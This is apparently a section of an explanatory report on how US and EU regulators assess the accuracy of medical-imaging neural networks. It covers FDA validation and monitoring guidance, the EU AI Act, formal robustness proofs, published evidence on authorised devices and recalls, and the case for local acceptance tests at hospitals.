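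Test scans should generally come from sites that supplied no development data (external validation), and the developers should have no access to them. FDA reviewers worry that a network may learn to recognise a scanner or a hospital instead of a disease. If one machine produced all the diseased scans in both the training and test data, the network could score well on the test by identifying the machine.

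The FDA considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, such as a mix of large academic hospitals and community hospitals. A manufacturer that uses foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. Testing at three sites can reveal a serious problem but proves little about other hospitals. Even if the three were chosen at random and the network passed at all of them, the exact binomial formula would support only the claim that at least 37% of hospitals would pass.

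Under the draft's appendix on performance validation, manufacturers should fix the study plan and success criteria in advance. To account for sampling error, they should then usually compare a limit of a two-sided 95% confidence interval with a performance goal. FDA reviewers do not generally accept a primary analysis based on the observed score alone. If a network is right about 540 of 600 patients, its observed accuracy is 90%, but the lower limit of the exact interval is about 87.3%, so it would meet a goal of 85% but not one of 90%. The two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Showing an accuracy of at least 95% therefore takes 72 patients with no mistakes, rather than the 59 needed when the allowed chance of error is 5%.

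A network can pass overall despite a poor result at one site. Suppose the 600 patients come equally from three hospitals, and the network is right about 96%, 96% and 78% of them. The total is still 540, so the network meets the goal of 85%. To expose such differences, FDA recommends reporting results separately by clinical site and scanner, as well as by sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease characteristics. But a subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. The results by site may therefore be too imprecise to establish a minimum accuracy at any one site.

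The appendix also covers two ways in which a test can exaggerate accuracy. One is to treat several observations from the same patient as independent. The other is to leave out scans that software rejected for poor quality before the network analysed them, because those may be the difficult ones. The FDA suggests counting all rejected scans as failures to see how much leaving them out could matter. If the software rejects 10% of scans and the network is right about 95% of the rest, the worst-case accuracy is 85.5%.

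For tools that help a radiologist make a decision, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares radiologists' performance with and without the tool. This is closer to what patients experience than the network's accuracy alone, but radiologists' trust in the network becomes another source of domain shift. Radiologists at the buyer's hospital may trust it more or less than those in the study did, so the result could differ there even if the network's accuracy is the same.

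### Updates and monitoring after sale

Testing before sale cannot cover future scanners or later changes in a hospital's patients. The FDA acknowledges that development and testing before release may not completely control these risks. It recommends that manufacturers monitor performance after release for changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data and how people use the device, and plan how to respond. Whether the FDA requires a monitoring plan depends on the device's route to market.

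| Route | Typical device | Monitoring plan |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to one already on the market | Generally not required unless the rules for that type of device include it |
| De Novo | A new type with low or moderate risk | The FDA may require one for this device and later devices of the same type |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The FDA may make one a condition of approval |

Monitoring also needs labels to detect a loss of accuracy reliably, because a large change in the images may be harmless, as the two pathology sites showed. Suppose a hospital labels 20 randomly chosen scans a month and raises an alarm if the network gets at least four wrong. If accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, the hospital has only a 35% chance of noticing in the first month. Even if accuracy stays at 95%, it has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it instead labels 100 scans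 a month and raises an alarm at 11 or more errors, its chance of detecting the drop in the first month rises to about 90%.

Once monitoring has found a problem, the manufacturer may want to retrain the network. FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) explains how a manufacturer can get a plan for future updates authorized along with the original device. The manufacturer then doesn't need a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

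According to the National Law Review, a plan has three components: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects on safety and effectiveness. For example, a manufacturer could plan to add scans from a new CT machine to the training data and release the updated network only if it reaches a stated sensitivity on new patients scanned with that machine. Such a plan is a practical response to domain shift because it commits the manufacturer to a test before anyone knows the result. However, it works only for changes the manufacturer foresaw, and each update still needs suitable labelled data.

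The FDA may rely even more on monitoring for generative AI, which could include models that write a report from a scan. FDA (2026), a discussion paper published in August 2026, proposes testing such devices first on benchmarks and then through clinical confirmation. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency considers it impractical to test every conceivable input, and that the proposal drew on how doctors train and qualify. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper is not guidance, even in draft.

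### What the European Union requires

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer must continually collect and assess clinical data, including after release, to verify that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. EU guidance on medical software divides this evaluation into three questions: whether the output is relevant to the patient's condition, whether the software computes it accurately and reliably, and whether it gives clinically useful results in the intended patients. An independent organisation called a notified body reviews the evidence for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

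The MDR lets a manufacturer rely on non-clinical evidence when clinical data would not be appropriate, provided it can justify doing so. A mathematical proof could in principle form part of that evidence. Relying on non-clinical evidence would be hard to justify for a network that diagnoses disease, because its performance can be tested directly on labelled scans and the proof would still depend on an assumption about future patients.

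Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article sets no numerical minimum and does not require a formal proof. Other articles require tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, and data that take account of the system's intended geographical and functional setting. A provider could therefore comply by testing a network on suitable patients and stating the result.

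These duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, they cover devices that need a notified body's assessment and either are AI systems or use one as a safety component. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the MDR already gives equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited. Devices placed on the market before 2 August 2028 will generally have to meet these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to systems intended for public authorities.

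Technical standards will probably determine how manufacturers demonstrate accuracy in practice. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a provider that follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Such a standard could give formal methods a recognised role even though the Act does not mention them.

### Where formal proofs receive credit

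The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The user defines a set of permitted inputs and a property to check, such as whether the network's answer stays the same throughout the set, then chooses a proof method. These proofs are the same kind as those that verify a network's output around a scan, and they have the same limits.

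The standard is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy for medical networks. Following it doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It could still help a manufacturer present a proof consistently, for instance by specifying the range of MRI bias fields under which a network's answers stay the same.

In its draft, FDA recommends assessing how well a network performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs, where the risk justifies it, and mentions possible sensitivity to rotation, brightness and random noise. Such a proof might fit into that assessment. But in the draft's sections on data, model development and validation, FDA does not mention mathematical proofs or offer to reduce clinical testing for a manufacturer that supplies one.

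Aviation gives proofs a larger role. For conventional aircraft software, the industry standard DO-333 allows developers to replace some tests with formal analysis. For neural networks, a 2020 study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean discussed the generalisation bounds covered earlier, using a network that helps aircraft to land. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks applicants to provide quantifiable guarantees of generalisation, but it is non-binding guidance for early projects.

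One reason for the difference is the level of safety that aviation demands. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that a network's diagnoses are at least 95% accurate takes 59 patients if it makes no mistakes. Medical regulators therefore have less reason to look for an alternative to testing, at least for average accuracy.

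An aircraft manufacturer also has more control over the inputs. EASA expects it to define the conditions in which the network will operate, such as the camera, altitude and weather, and to show that the data cover them. These conditions correspond to $Q$, the set of domains in which the guarantee must hold. A medical software manufacturer could likewise restrict a network to certain scanners and protocols, but it cannot control which patients arrive or how radiologists label their scans. The FDA recognises that manufacturers cannot completely control the environments in which hospitals use their devices.

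Even in aviation, a generalisation bound does not cover domain shift, so the manufacturer still has to show that its data represent flight conditions. Aviation differs from medical imaging in that engineers can specify and monitor many of those conditions with physical measurements.

### How manufacturers tested authorised devices

Published evidence for authorised devices has often fallen short of what the FDA's draft recommends. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed the public summaries of 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 93 devices reported no test at more than one site, and 126 devices had only retrospective tests. These devices predate the draft, so the figures reflect earlier expectations.

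*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 505 (56%). For another 218, the device summary explicitly stated that the manufacturer had done no such study. Of the 505, only 41 had prospective studies, which collect new data according to a plan, and 12 had randomised ones.

The shortage of multi-site tests is a more serious obstacle to a valid accuracy floor than the small number of prospective studies, because it leaves a buyer with little idea of how much performance varies between sites. Prospective studies matter less because a retrospective sample can still be random. However, public summaries may omit tests that manufacturers submitted to the FDA, and both reviews cover many kinds of AI device, not only networks for CT and MRI volumes.

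Recalls provide some evidence that limited validation leads to problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 182 recalls to 60 of 950 authorised devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

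Recalls so soon after authorisation suggest that some problems were already present when the devices went on sale, and a test at more hospitals might have found them. But the evidence does not prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies accounted for most of the recalls, and their devices may have more users to discover faults. A faulty software update can also lead to a recall even if the original test was thorough.

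### Why labelled target scans usually decide

A manufacturer's claim is about the network's intended patients, so a regulator needs evidence about those patients. A random sample of them with reliable labels provides it directly. Every other method of guaranteeing accuracy requires an assumption about the target hospital. For example, importance weighting assumes covariate shift, the disagreement bound assumes a strong enough critic, and a smoothing certificate for MRI bias fields assumes that the hospitals differ only in those fields.

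To check the theorem's premises, a hospital would need labelled scans of its own. But once it has a random labelled sample, it can calculate a lower bound on the model's accuracy without relying on those premises. The theorem therefore saves no labelling work, which is probably the strongest practical reason for regulators to prefer tests.

The argument is weaker for rare events. Suppose an MRI scanner produces an unusually strong bias field in one patient in 10,000. A test with 59 patients has a 0.6% chance of including such a case, whereas a proof could cover the whole range of bias fields. A regulator could reasonably accept a proof as a supplement to clinical testing when the form of the failure is known. The regulator would need evidence that the proof covers a realistic range, but a physicist can measure a bias field without labelling disease in the scans.

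### The case for a test at the buyer's hospital

The labelled scans used to support an authorisation rarely come from the hospital that buys the network. A good average result at three test sites chosen by the manufacturer does not rule out a bad result at the buyer's own site. The buyer wants to know how the network will perform with its own patients, scanners and radiologists, but the regulator has assessed it for the intended patients as a group.

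A local acceptance test would address this gap. Hospitals already check new scanners before using them on patients, and they could check a network in a similar way. In a shadow deployment, the network analyses incoming scans but doctors do not see its answers. The hospital compares a random sample of those answers with labels from its own experts. If the hospital uses the results only to decide whether to switch the network on, patients face no additional risk from the network during the test.

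The main objection is the amount of expert time required. An expert who spends 15 minutes per patient would need about 15 hours to check 59 outlines, and a hospital that uses ten products would need about 150 hours. Existing radiology reports can reduce the work for diagnoses, but they may omit the same faint lesions that the network misses. Small hospitals would also struggle to find enough patients with rare diseases. Requiring a full test everywhere could therefore keep useful networks out of the places with the fewest radiologists.

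Good networks can also fail small tests by chance, as the earlier example with 59 patients showed. A hospital could instead begin with a test for large losses in accuracy. If it samples 30 patients and investigates when the network makes at least four errors, a network with 95% accuracy has about a 6% chance of triggering an investigation, and one with 75% accuracy has about a 96% chance. This test would catch many serious failures with about half the labelling work of the 59-patient test, but it wouldn't prove a high minimum accuracy.

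Under the AI Act, hospitals that use high-risk systems will have to follow the instructions, monitor the systems' operation and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties encourage local checks but do not require hospitals to test accuracy on labelled scans. Regulators could make such tests easier by asking manufacturers to supply a protocol and software. If hospitals used the same pass mark and shared their results, including failures, regulators would also learn how much accuracy varies between hospitals, although those that volunteer may differ from the rest.
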